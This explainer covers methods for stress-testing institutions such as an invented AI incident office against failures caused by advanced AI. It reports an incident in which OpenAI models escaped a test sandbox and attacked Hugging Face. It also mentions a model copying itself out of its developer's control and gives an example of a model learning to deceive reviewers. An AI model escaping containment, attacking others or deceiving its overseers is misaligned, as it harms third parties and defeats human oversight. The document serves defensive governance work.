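# Stress-testing institutions against failures caused by advanced AI: methods, evidence and the choice of mitigations

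## What it means to stress-test an institution against advanced AI

Stress-testing an institution means deliberately looking for the conditions under which it would stop doing its job. Supervisors already test banks this way, and armies test their own plans. Advanced AI gives courts, regulators, ministries and companies a new reason to do the same, because much of their work rests on unwritten assumptions, some of which may stop holding as AI systems get faster and more capable. For example, they may assume that a crisis leaves time for a meeting, or that investigators can find out who caused it. A stress test is a way to find out which assumptions would fail, and what else would fail with them, before a real emergency.

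### A fifteen-day rule and a weekend attack

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

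In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to an isolated test environment. The models escaped to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, which is about one every twelve seconds.

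The attack peaked between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the breach on the 16th. On the 17th OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until the 20th. A 15-day period starting then would have ended on 4 August, 22 days after the peak.

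Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer, outside a test meant to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho treats the attack as plainly outside the law. Arnold and Llerena think coverage is unclear, and they identify a more serious problem. A company has to settle a contested legal question before it knows whether to report, and often the facts needed to settle it would emerge only through the report.

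### The basic terms

An *institution* is an organisation or body of rules that performs a public function, such as a regulator, a court system, a statute or a supervised bank. California's SB 53 is an institution, and so is the office that receives the reports it requires.

A *failure mode* is a specific way in which an institution stops performing its function, stated with its cause and effect. For example, a developer does not notice for a week that its agents are attacking someone, so the reporting clock starts late and the state hears of the attack after it has ended. "California is too slow for AI" is too vague to be a usable failure mode. Whether a delay counts as a failure depends on the institution's function. An office that collects evidence for future laws can tolerate a three-week delay, and Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed timetables for many events of this kind, but the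 same delay would be a failure for an office that is supposed to help stop an attack.

A *stress test* is any structured attempt to find the conditions under which an institution or policy fails. One form is the *red team*, a group of people or AI systems that attacks a plan, law or organisation as a motivated opponent would. Another is the *tabletop exercise*, a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. Both usually start from a *scenario*, a concrete account of how events might unfold, which serves as a way to test a plan rather than as a forecast.

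People face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of events or the right model of them. Most decisions about advanced AI involve it. A *mitigation* is a measure that prevents a failure, detects it, limits its harm or speeds recovery from it.

### Testing the institution and testing the model

In AI companies, "red-teaming" usually means having people or programs probe a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this misses most of the purpose of red teams, which should examine the whole system around a model, from the first decision to build it through to its retirement. A test of an institution is broader still. The tester assumes some AI behaviour and examines what the court or regulator does next. A model test can miss an institution's failures entirely.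 For example, OpenAI was testing its models in July, but that test could not have shown that the state's definition of an incident would exclude the result.

Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested five universities in Western Australia by checking 133 public documents against 15 scenarios, without running any AI models. The scenarios were grouped into families, each taking one familiar activity and raising the AI's independence in three steps. For example, a student drafts with AI help, then has an AI produce an assignment, then leaves a whole semester's work to it. For each of the 75 pairings of a university with a scenario, Poudyal checked six things, including whether the documents recognised the situation, who had authority to decide and by what criteria, and what the person affected should do next. A good answer on one check could not make up for a missing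 answer on another.

The documents settled 6 of the 75 cases outright and left 14 more to a named authority with stated criteria. The other 55 had no determinate answer. At the lowest level of AI independence, 16 of the 25 cases had a workable route, compared with 4 at the middle level and none at the highest. In 50 cases the documents named someone responsible, but only generically, without adequate criteria or a process. These counts come from one coder applying a deliberately strict rule. Poudyal also studied only documents, not actual decisions, and a sensible dean might have handled cases the documents left open. Still, the method shows where the rules stop giving an answer, which a list of policies cannot show.

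### Where the methods come from

The wargame is the earliest forerunner of this kind of stress test. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, hence "red team". An officer planning alone tends to assume the enemy will act in ways that suit the plan, but in the game someone else played the enemy. The idea was later used outside wargames. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to attack classified computer systems. Israeli intelligence, whose analysts had agreed in 1973 that Arab troop movements were no threat, set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

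Scenario work developed at RAND, the American research institute, in the 1960s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits Herman Kahn and other strategists there with pioneering it. Planners had no statistics on nuclear war to extrapolate from, but scenarios let them prepare for a plausible event without first agreeing that it was likely. RAND also developed a tabletop format called the Day After exercise.

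Royal Dutch Shell then used scenarios to inform its business decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the usual account, in which Shell came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors because it had planned with scenarios. This account helps explain why businesses adopted the technique, but it is weak evidence that the technique works, because it covers one firm and one shock, and the best-known version is by Pierre Wack, one of Shell's own planners.

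Bank stress tests, which spread after the 2008 financial crisis, made stress-testing quantitative and attached consequences to the results. A supervisor devises a scenario of severe recession, applies it to all the large banks at the same time and calculates whether each would have enough capital to survive without a public bailout. Because every bank faces the same shock, the supervisor can also look for contagion, where one bank's losses cause its creditors to fail. Financial regulators have begun to extend such tests to AI.

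### Why AI is a hard case

Financial supervisors who design a recession scenario can check how past recessions affected mortgage defaults, but there are few comparable records for AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI governance with nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, where institutions built trust and shared procedures over decades of practice. It argues that AI governance has to develop the same capacity before the events that would normally teach it. AI incidents are also harder to classify than nuclear accidents. For example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls could fall under two agencies or neither. Mengesha prefers robust decision making, which tests a policy against hundreds of plausible futures instead of one forecast.

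In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits for better data may leave people exposed. The data that institutions already collect can also mislead. Financial firms test their resilience largely by asking how long a service could be down. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that an AI service that never goes down can still be wrong all the time, and a test that measures outages will not detect the errors.

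Speed also matters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's engineers used AI to reconstruct an attack of more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Few public bodies could do that now. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) uses the term "speed asymmetry" for the wider problem of new incidents arriving faster than an organisation can reform itself after earlier ones.

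One model can also fail in many places at once. If twenty agencies process claims with the same model, a flaw in it affects all twenty, and none has staff to lend the others. The evidence for this risk is thinner. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems because failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life, but this is an argument from analogy, unsupported by any measured accident rate. The July attack fits the analogy in one respect, since all of the agents involved, about 700 by the count Forlini reports, ran on a handful of models.

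AI can attack an institution or help test and defend it, and the two uses face different obstacles. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in. But when its staff fed the attack logs to leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They advise other defenders to have such a model checked and ready beforehand. An afternoon's tabletop exercise with realistic logs would probably have revealed the same problem.

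### The argument that institutions set the pace

Some researchers doubt that speed is the main worry. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because inventing a method, building applications on it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes with separate timescales. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years.

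If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a list of failure modes should include slow failures as well as sudden disasters. Examples are a drug regulator whose trial rules cannot handle ten times as many candidates, and a benefits office whose staff gradually stop checking the software's recommendations. The same researchers call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want serious reform of institutions, so they do not oppose this kind of work.

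Their argument is about adoption, however, and some failures can happen before the institution adopts AI. A benefits office can't control when fraudsters start using it, and Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents in. So it helps to ask, for each failure mode, who has to adopt AI before it can happen. If only attackers or only the people filing claims have to, the institution's own slowness gives no protection and the test should come early. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable result and on open-ended ones. This is another reason to test break-ins early, since their success can be checked. Tests of a months-long campaign to influence a regulator might come later, but dropping them altogether assumes that the gap will last.

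### The working cycle

Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that crises tend to activate existing governance mechanisms rather than create new ones. Whatever a test recommends therefore has to be in place before a crisis. The steps of a stress test are given below in order, with SB 53 as the example.

1. Choose the institution and write down its function. For SB 53, decide whether the reports are there to inform later laws or to help contain an incident.
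2. List the failure modes, each with a cause and an effect.
3. Test. Replay the July attack hour by hour, for example, and note when each official would first have known of it.
4. Choose mitigations. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the emergency.
5. Assign each mitigation to a named person, with a date and the money to do it.
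6. Test again. A quick-notice rule might bury the office in trivial reports, and how California should triage incident information is, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, one of the choices the state still has to make.

Institutions tend to skip the last two steps, tracking the findings and checking that the fixes have not caused new problems. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming without them is only for show.

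### The AI incident office

Real institutions differ too much for any one of them to serve in every example. The UK, for instance, has no effective AI incident reporting system, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The examples here therefore use an invented national body, the AI incident office. Its 40 staff, including 15 technical analysts and 8 lawyers, work weekdays, and one duty officer is on call at weekends. The office can demand documents from developers and order a model taken offline. Developers must report a serious incident, meaning one that kills or seriously injures someone or disrupts an essential service, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The duty officer sorts each report within 2 working days. The analysts then have 10 working days to write an assessment and the developer has 5 to answer it, after which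 the director signs the order or refuses. In an emergency the director may sign without the developer's answer, but the order then lapses after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. If the July attack had counted as a serious incident and everyone had used the full time allowed under the ordinary procedure, the report would have arrived on 4 August and the order on 27 August, 45 days after the attack peaked.

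## Choosing what to test and listing how it could fail

### Setting the scope

Testers can't test everything the AI incident office does. It hires staff, keeps records and answers ministers' questions, and much of that could go wrong without hurting anyone. So before looking for failures, the testers write down the function they care about, the people who depend on it, and a measurable point at which the office has stopped performing that function.

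Suppose the office's function is to stop a dangerous AI model from doing further harm. A company whose servers are under attack needs the office to act quickly, while a hospital that uses the same model every day needs the office not to switch it off by mistake. The failure point could then be that the office has made no decision within 48 hours of a credible report, weekends included. The terms need definitions too, or people will argue about them after the test. Here a decision is a signed order or a written refusal from the director, and a credible report is one from a developer, or from a victim who supplies logs.

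Checking that sentence against the office's procedure exposes a problem. The ordinary procedure allows 17 working days between a report and an order, so only the emergency route can meet the limit. But the duty officer has 2 working days just to sort a report, so a report that arrives on a Friday evening can wait until Tuesday evening, about 96 hours, without anyone breaking a rule.

The time limit should be based on how fast the harm grows. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so even a 48-hour limit would have allowed most of it to happen. Staff who set their own limit will tend to choose one they already meet.

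Majumdar and colleagues advise people planning an AI system to write down what it must never do as well as what they want from it, because this often reveals unnoticed assumptions. The same advice applies to an office. The incident office, for example, might rule that it must never cut off a model a hospital relies on without warning the hospital first. If testers measured only speed, an office could pass by signing every order, including orders that broke this rule.

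Once the testers have fixed the scope, they can list failure modes. Engineers in nuclear safety and flight control have structured ways of analysing accidents before they happen, but according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people who assess AI risk do not yet use them widely. Five methods follow, each applied to the incident office.

### Assumption-based planning

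RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had been trying to plan 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) say planners should begin with what their existing plan takes for granted, which is something they can know. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes to those plans or operations, and vulnerable if an event that is plausible within the planning period would make it false.

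In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that matter "load-bearing" and illustrates the idea with a plan for a romantic dinner. The assumption that the other person is available is load-bearing, because there is no dinner without them. It is also vulnerable on a first date, but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

The method has five steps. Planners identify the load-bearing assumptions, work out which are vulnerable, and choose signposts that would warn that an assumption is failing (a later section covers these). They then define shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Repairing an unreliable car before the dinner is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

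The incident office assumes, for example, that somebody can switch a model off. Its orders go to the company that runs the model, so if nobody can switch it off, the office's main power is useless. The assumption is also vulnerable, and for some models it has already failed. An order to the developer of a freely downloadable model, such as the one Hugging Face turned to in July, would not stop the copies on other people's machines. As a shaping action, the office could seek the power to order cloud companies to stop running a named model. As a hedge, it could prepare public warnings with defensive instructions for cases where no order would work. The assumption that the 15 analysts will go on sharing one building is also vulnerable, but little depends on it, so the office can leave it alone.

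Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar suggests showing an outsider the list and describing it as every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because the outsider will often add one that was too obvious for the planners to write down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans appeared to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

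The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions of this kind, but acknowledges that the surprises it prevented are hard to count. Dewar and colleagues say that following one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find an exercise useful even if it prevents no failures.

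Still, the method takes few resources and suits an institution with a settled plan and an uncertain future. It works less well on a tentative plan, because planners who haven't yet had to divide up staff and money haven't made the trade-offs that reveal the critical assumptions. Dewar also expects it to add little in a stable world, where there are fewer assumptions to overlook.

### The premortem

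A premortem is a meeting held after people have made a plan but before they carry it out. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the steps as the psychologist Gary Klein described them in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet to be polite or to protect themselves politically. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason, and they keep taking turns until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

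At the incident office, the leader might say, "It is December 2027. A model disabled the booking systems of three hospitals on a Saturday, and we did nothing until Tuesday. Why?" A junior analyst might write that the director never answers the phone at weekends, which the analyst would be unlikely to volunteer in an ordinary planning meeting. Klein describes a similar case, in which a team was building software for military air-campaign planners. One member, who had said nothing before the premortem, used it to point out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

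Advocates of the premortem often say that it makes people 30 per cent better at identifying why things will go wrong. The figure comes from an experiment published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Collins points out that the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's 2007 article nevertheless described the result as a 30 per cent increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", and cited no other research.

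In a later experiment, from 2010, which Collins also describes, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a drop in confidence, among 53 students who considered how a university might respond to a security breach. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and people working alone. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, and these studies could not establish that.

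A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closest to measuring what an institution would want to know. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used ordinary brainstorming and others used a premortem. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. By Collins's account, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. Because the plan came from a real case, the panel could also check which teams had spotted the serious risks that people missed at the time, and the premortem teams did better on this too. However, this is only one study, and it concerned an engineering project.

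EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. It judged the technique strongly favourably, but the site had identified the technique as a success before the review began.

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less overconfident, but also more inclined to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results than people who hadn't done a premortem. The participants were working alone on personal tasks, so the finding may not carry over to a team with a shared plan. However, an office has an obvious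 outsider to blame, and staff could list late reports and unhelpful developers without ever mentioning their own two-day sorting rule. The leader can guard against this by asking each person for at least one cause that the office controls.

Premortems carry extra risks in government. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend them for national security planning, and Miller used them in reviews of a couple of dozen US military concepts. They warn that a plan's opponents inside government may quote the results against it, that the press or Congress may obtain the results, and that some participants may use the exercise to water the plan down. Their solution was to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This protects candour, but without a record nobody can check later whether the office fixed anything. One compromise is to add the failure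 modes to the office's own list without recording who said what.

A premortem takes an afternoon and is worth running on almost any plan just before launch. It draws out what people already know or half suspect. If nobody in the room understands how AI agents behave, the premortem will miss the failures that depend on that behavior, so the office should invite someone with that knowledge.

### The reverse stress test

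A reverse stress test starts with an institution's failure and works back to the events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with an event and checks whether the institution would survive. British supervisors began to require reverse stress tests of banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when firms had passed their own tests by choosing mild scenarios. A bank can't pass a reverse stress test this way, because the test starts from the bank's collapse.

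The incident office already has its failure point, so the tester writes "no decision within 48 hours of a credible report" at the top of a page and asks what could cause it. Either nobody recognises the report as urgent, or somebody does but the director does not decide in time. The tester then asks what could cause each of these, and continues until the causes are events that someone could observe or count.

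Engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. It joins causes with OR where any one of them is enough, and with AND where the failure needs all of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how fault trees help analysts find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the failure. At the office, one such combination is that the director is unreachable and no deputy has the power to sign. Either alone would be harmless, and the office can remove the combination by appointing a deputy who can sign.

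If the office instead accepts reports from anyone, the tester can calculate how many it can handle. If the weekend duty officer needs 20 minutes to read a report and can work 12 hours a day, the limit is 72 reports in a weekend. If 1,000 arrive on a Friday night, in no useful order, one genuine emergency among them has about a 7 per cent chance of being read by Sunday night. One person with a language model can now send 1,000 plausible and distinct incident reports in an evening, which a few years ago took a sizeable organisation. The tester has found a breaking point without forecasting anything, and the office can decide whether a capacity of 72 reports is enough.

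This method suits an institution that knows which outcome it cannot accept but has little idea of what might cause it. It finds only routes to the failure at the top of the tree, so analysts must repeat it for each kind of failure. The office, for example, would need a second tree for switching off the wrong model. Analysts can also use a fault tree to calculate probabilities, but they should be wary of doing so for advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that for catastrophic AI risks people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them.

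### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a process one step at a time. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) summarises it in three stages: listing the functions of a component or the steps of a process, identifying how each can go wrong, and identifying the cause and effect of each failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the component is the training meant to make a model behave well. The failure is that the model learns to deceive. The cause is that training rewards answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals.

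For the incident office, the tester would consider in turn the sorting of reports, the analysts' assessment, the developer's answer and the director's signature. At the sorting step, the duty officer might mark an urgent report as routine because its author is a frightened customer who does not use technical language. The report would then join the ordinary queue and take weeks to process.

Many organisations then rank the failures by a risk priority number. They score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detection (where 10 means that nobody is likely to notice in time), and multiply:

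risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose the office could order the wrong model offline, so that a hospital loses the software it uses to decide which patients to treat first. The team scores this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and multiplies the scores to get 90. The office might also send developers duplicate requests for documents. The team scores this 3, 6 and 5, which also gives 90, so the method assigns the two failures equal priority.

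The scores are only ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 different products, and 21 of the combinations come to exactly 90, including some with a severity of 1.

Small disagreements also matter. If one member of the team thinks the hospital error deserves a 3 for occurrence instead of a 2, its score jumps from 90 to 135, while raising the duplicate requests from 6 to 7 only increases their score to 105. A car manufacturer may have decades of warranty claims to settle whether a brake failure should score 2 or 3, but the incident office has no comparable records. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes the deceptive model as catastrophic, unlikely and extremely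 hard to detect. A team might score that 10, 2 and 10, for a product of 200, which would rank it below a moderate, frequent nuisance with scores of 5, 9 and 5, for a product of 225.

The American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook in 2019 and replaced it with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight. An office can use a simpler method and examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores, before discussing the rest. A later section covers the separate question of which failures to spend money on.

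FMEA is worth the effort where the institution has a written procedure with distinct steps. Its tedium is partly why it works, because people have to look at the dull steps they would skip in a brainstorm. But it examines failures one at a time, so it can miss accidents in which every step works as intended.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with accidents of that kind. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the view that many accidents come from poor control of a system whose parts all work. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as a patient's death, and then lists hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss if other conditions were bad enough. A dangerous model that keeps running is one hazard, and a hospital without software it needs is another.

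Then the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Here the director sends orders to developers, who control their models, and a judge can confirm an order or let it lapse. The diagram already shows that the office relies mostly on the developer for information about the model and about the developer's own conduct. In July the office would have learned nothing this way for days, because OpenAI itself did not yet know.

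The analyst now considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe. An example of an instruction is the director's order to take a model offline.

- The order is missing. The director does not sign one, and the model goes on attacking hospitals.
- The order itself does harm. The director switches off a model that was not responsible, and a hospital loses its software.
- The timing is wrong. The order arrives after the harm, as it would have in July under the ordinary procedure.
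- The duration is wrong. The order ends before the danger does, or continues long after the developer has fixed the fault.

Wrong duration is the easiest of the four to overlook. If the director signs a 72-hour emergency order at six on a Friday evening and Monday is a public holiday, the order lapses at six on Monday, before any court has opened to confirm it. The model is then running again, even though everyone has done their job. An FMEA of the office alone could easily miss this, because the failure depends on the court's calendar as well as the office's rule.

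Finally, the analyst asks why a sensible person would give, or fail to give, each unsafe instruction. For example, the director may switch off the wrong model because two developers sell the same model under different names, or may hesitate because of an earlier mistake. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and bring pressure to relax standards, so a wrong order could delay the next correct one.

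STPA takes the most time of the five methods, but it is worth the time where several bodies, or people and software, share control. It is still largely untried on government offices. Even for machine learning systems, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* says only that the method may apply.

A team that doesn't have weeks could use the Structured What-If Technique, one of the brainstorming methods that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses. Participants combine "what if" questions with prepared guidewords such as timing and amount. By asking "What if the order comes late?", the group will find some of the same problems as it would with STPA, though without a diagram it can easily forget the court.

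### Eight failure modes for the AI incident office

The methods overlap. For example, several of them would reveal the missing deputy. After merging the duplicates, a tester might have the eight failure modes in the table below. The last column shows who has to adopt AI before each failure can happen.

| Failure mode | Cause and effect | The office has failed when | Who must adopt AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
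| Overload by volume | People use AI to write reports faster than staff can read them, so an urgent one waits in the queue. | A credible report goes unread for 24 hours. | Senders of reports |
| Decisions slower than events | AI agents act every few seconds while officials wait for documents, so the order comes after the harm. | The director has not decided 48 hours after a credible report. | Attackers, or a developer that loses control |
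| Lost attribution | Agents work through hijacked accounts or run on a model anyone can download, so the office does not know whom to order to stop. | 48 hours pass and the office cannot name anyone to receive the order. | Attackers |
| Unclear category | The harm fits no legal definition, so lawyers debate the office's powers while it spreads. | Two of the office's lawyers read the same report and disagree on whether the office may act. | Users of AI, or attackers |
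| Dependence on the firms it oversees | Only the developer has the logs and the skill to read them, so the office repeats the developer's account. | Analysts cannot check a central finding against evidence from anyone else. | Developers |
| Shared failure of AI tools | The office sorts and assesses reports with one model, so a single flaw defeats both steps. | The tools miss a planted urgent report at both steps. | The office |
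| Capture | Developers use AI to answer every draft order at great length, and staff who hope to work for them give way. | The office repeatedly softens orders without new evidence. | Developers |
| Gradual loss of human competence | Analysts approve the AI's drafts for years, so nobody can tell when one is wrong. | Analysts without the tool cannot finish a past case in 10 working days. | The office |

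The thresholds are illustrative, and a real office would argue about each of them.

The row on unclear categories covers harms that, unlike a cyberattack, may not be recognisable as incidents. Mengesha gives the example of psychological harm that emerges slowly among vulnerable people who talk to a model for months. Another example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. The incident office's reporting rule would not cover this case because the model has not yet injured anyone or disrupted an essential service, but many people would still want the office to know about it.

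Some of these failures can cause others. An office with 1,000 reports in its queue will probably buy an AI tool to sort them. The tool relieves the overload but exposes the office to a shared failure. After a few years, the staff may no longer be able to sort reports by hand. The tool could also refuse to work in an emergency, as commercial models did for Hugging Face. The repeat test should therefore start from a new list of the ways the plan could fail once it includes the mitigation.

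### Slow failures and gradual disempowerment

The 48-hour limit catches fast failures but misses capture, dependence on developers and the loss of human competence, which can all get worse while the office meets its target every time. For example, an office could meet the limit by copying the developer's account and signing it. So the scope needs a second failure point for slow decline. It could be based on the exercise in the last row of the table, in which analysts work through an old case without AI and outsiders mark the result.

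In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described the same process across a whole society and called it *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes. If AI takes over the work, the people who run an institution need everyone else less and have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without an attack or a power-seeking AI system, and each step can look sensible to the person who takes it.

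A developer might supply the incident office with an AI tool that drafts better assessments than the analysts do. The finance ministry would notice and cut the 15 analysts to 5, then to 2. The director, who is not a technical expert, would sign what the tool produces, because nobody left could give a reason not to. On paper the office would have kept all its powers, and its figures would have improved every year.

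The argument depends on whether formal powers are enough once people's work no longer matters. A critic can reply that the director still has the legal authority to refuse, that voters can still remove the government, and that retired people have considerable political influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal powers matter only if people are able to use them, and that institutions under competitive pressure will find human participation slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades partly supports the critic, since a slow change gives people time to object. But a slow change is also harder to notice, because no single year looks like a failure.

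Nobody has measured the process across a whole society, and the argument remains theoretical. It is much easier to test inside one office, where the tester can count how often staff overrule the tool and how often they were right to, and can repeat the unaided case every year. Of the five methods, assumption-based planning with a ten-year horizon is the most likely to find this kind of failure, because most plans assume, without stating it, that staff will be able to check the tool. A premortem can also find it if the leader sets the imagined failure ten years ahead instead of next winter.

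### The six-component model of strategic red teaming

A list of failures does not tell the director how good the evidence behind a plan is. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes a way to grade it. The work addresses company boards that are about to approve a large commitment to AI. Janssen argues that ordinary risk registers list threats to a plan that everyone has already accepted, and seldom ask whether the claims that justified the plan were true. The proposed red team examines those claims before approval, in six parts. For an incident office that is about to buy an AI sorting tool, they would come to roughly this:

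1. Mission alignment. Does the tool serve the office's function, or is the office buying it because other agencies have one?
2. Assumption mapping. Which claims must be true for the purchase to make sense, and what observation would prove each one false?
3. Dependency stress testing. What happens if the supplier fails, alone or together with something else, and could the office leave?
4. Economic fragility. Is the tool still worthwhile if it costs more than planned and saves less time?
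5. Regulatory exposure. Does the office know its own legal duties as a user of AI, and has it made someone responsible for each?
6. Accountability boundaries. When the tool buries an urgent report, who can explain the error, override the tool and put things right?

The second part resembles assumption-based planning, but Janssen also grades each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted by evidence, or unknown. If the supplier says the tool catches 99 per cent of urgent reports but will not release its test data, the claim is only asserted, and Janssen would record the refusal as a separate finding. A grade describes the evidence for an assumption, so "tested" does not mean a high probability of success.

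Janssen also sets strict rules to keep the red team independent. The people who want the plan approved may not narrow the red team's scope or soften or delete its findings, though they may correct factual errors in its report. The red team reports directly to an independent committee and may not earn money from carrying the plan out. The board then records what it decided and which weak assumptions it accepted. Miller and Rosenblum instead advise writing nothing down, but the two approaches suit different stages. Staff may speak more freely in an unrecorded premortem while they can still change the plan. Once someone has to approve spending public money, there should be a record of what they knew.

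Janssen states that no organisation has yet tested the model in practice, and suggests four ways to do it: apply the model to failed AI projects and see whether it would have exposed the weak assumptions; give it to some boards but not others in a simulated decision; have independent reviewers grade the same assumptions and compare their grades; and try it on a live decision. Janssen also calls for comparisons with premortems and ordinary audits, which cost less. Comparing reviewers' grades is the cheapest way to start. The incident office could give two teams the same 20 assumptions about its sorting tool. If one team marked as "tested" what the other marked as "asserted", the grades would not yet be reliable enough to guide a decision.

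## Writing scenarios that put a policy to the test

A list of failure modes treats each failure separately, so it does not show what people would do between one failure and the next. A policy often fails at that stage because somebody responds in a way its drafters did not expect. Writing a story in which the policy is in force takes little effort and can reveal such responses before anyone adopts it.

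### Scenario scrutiny

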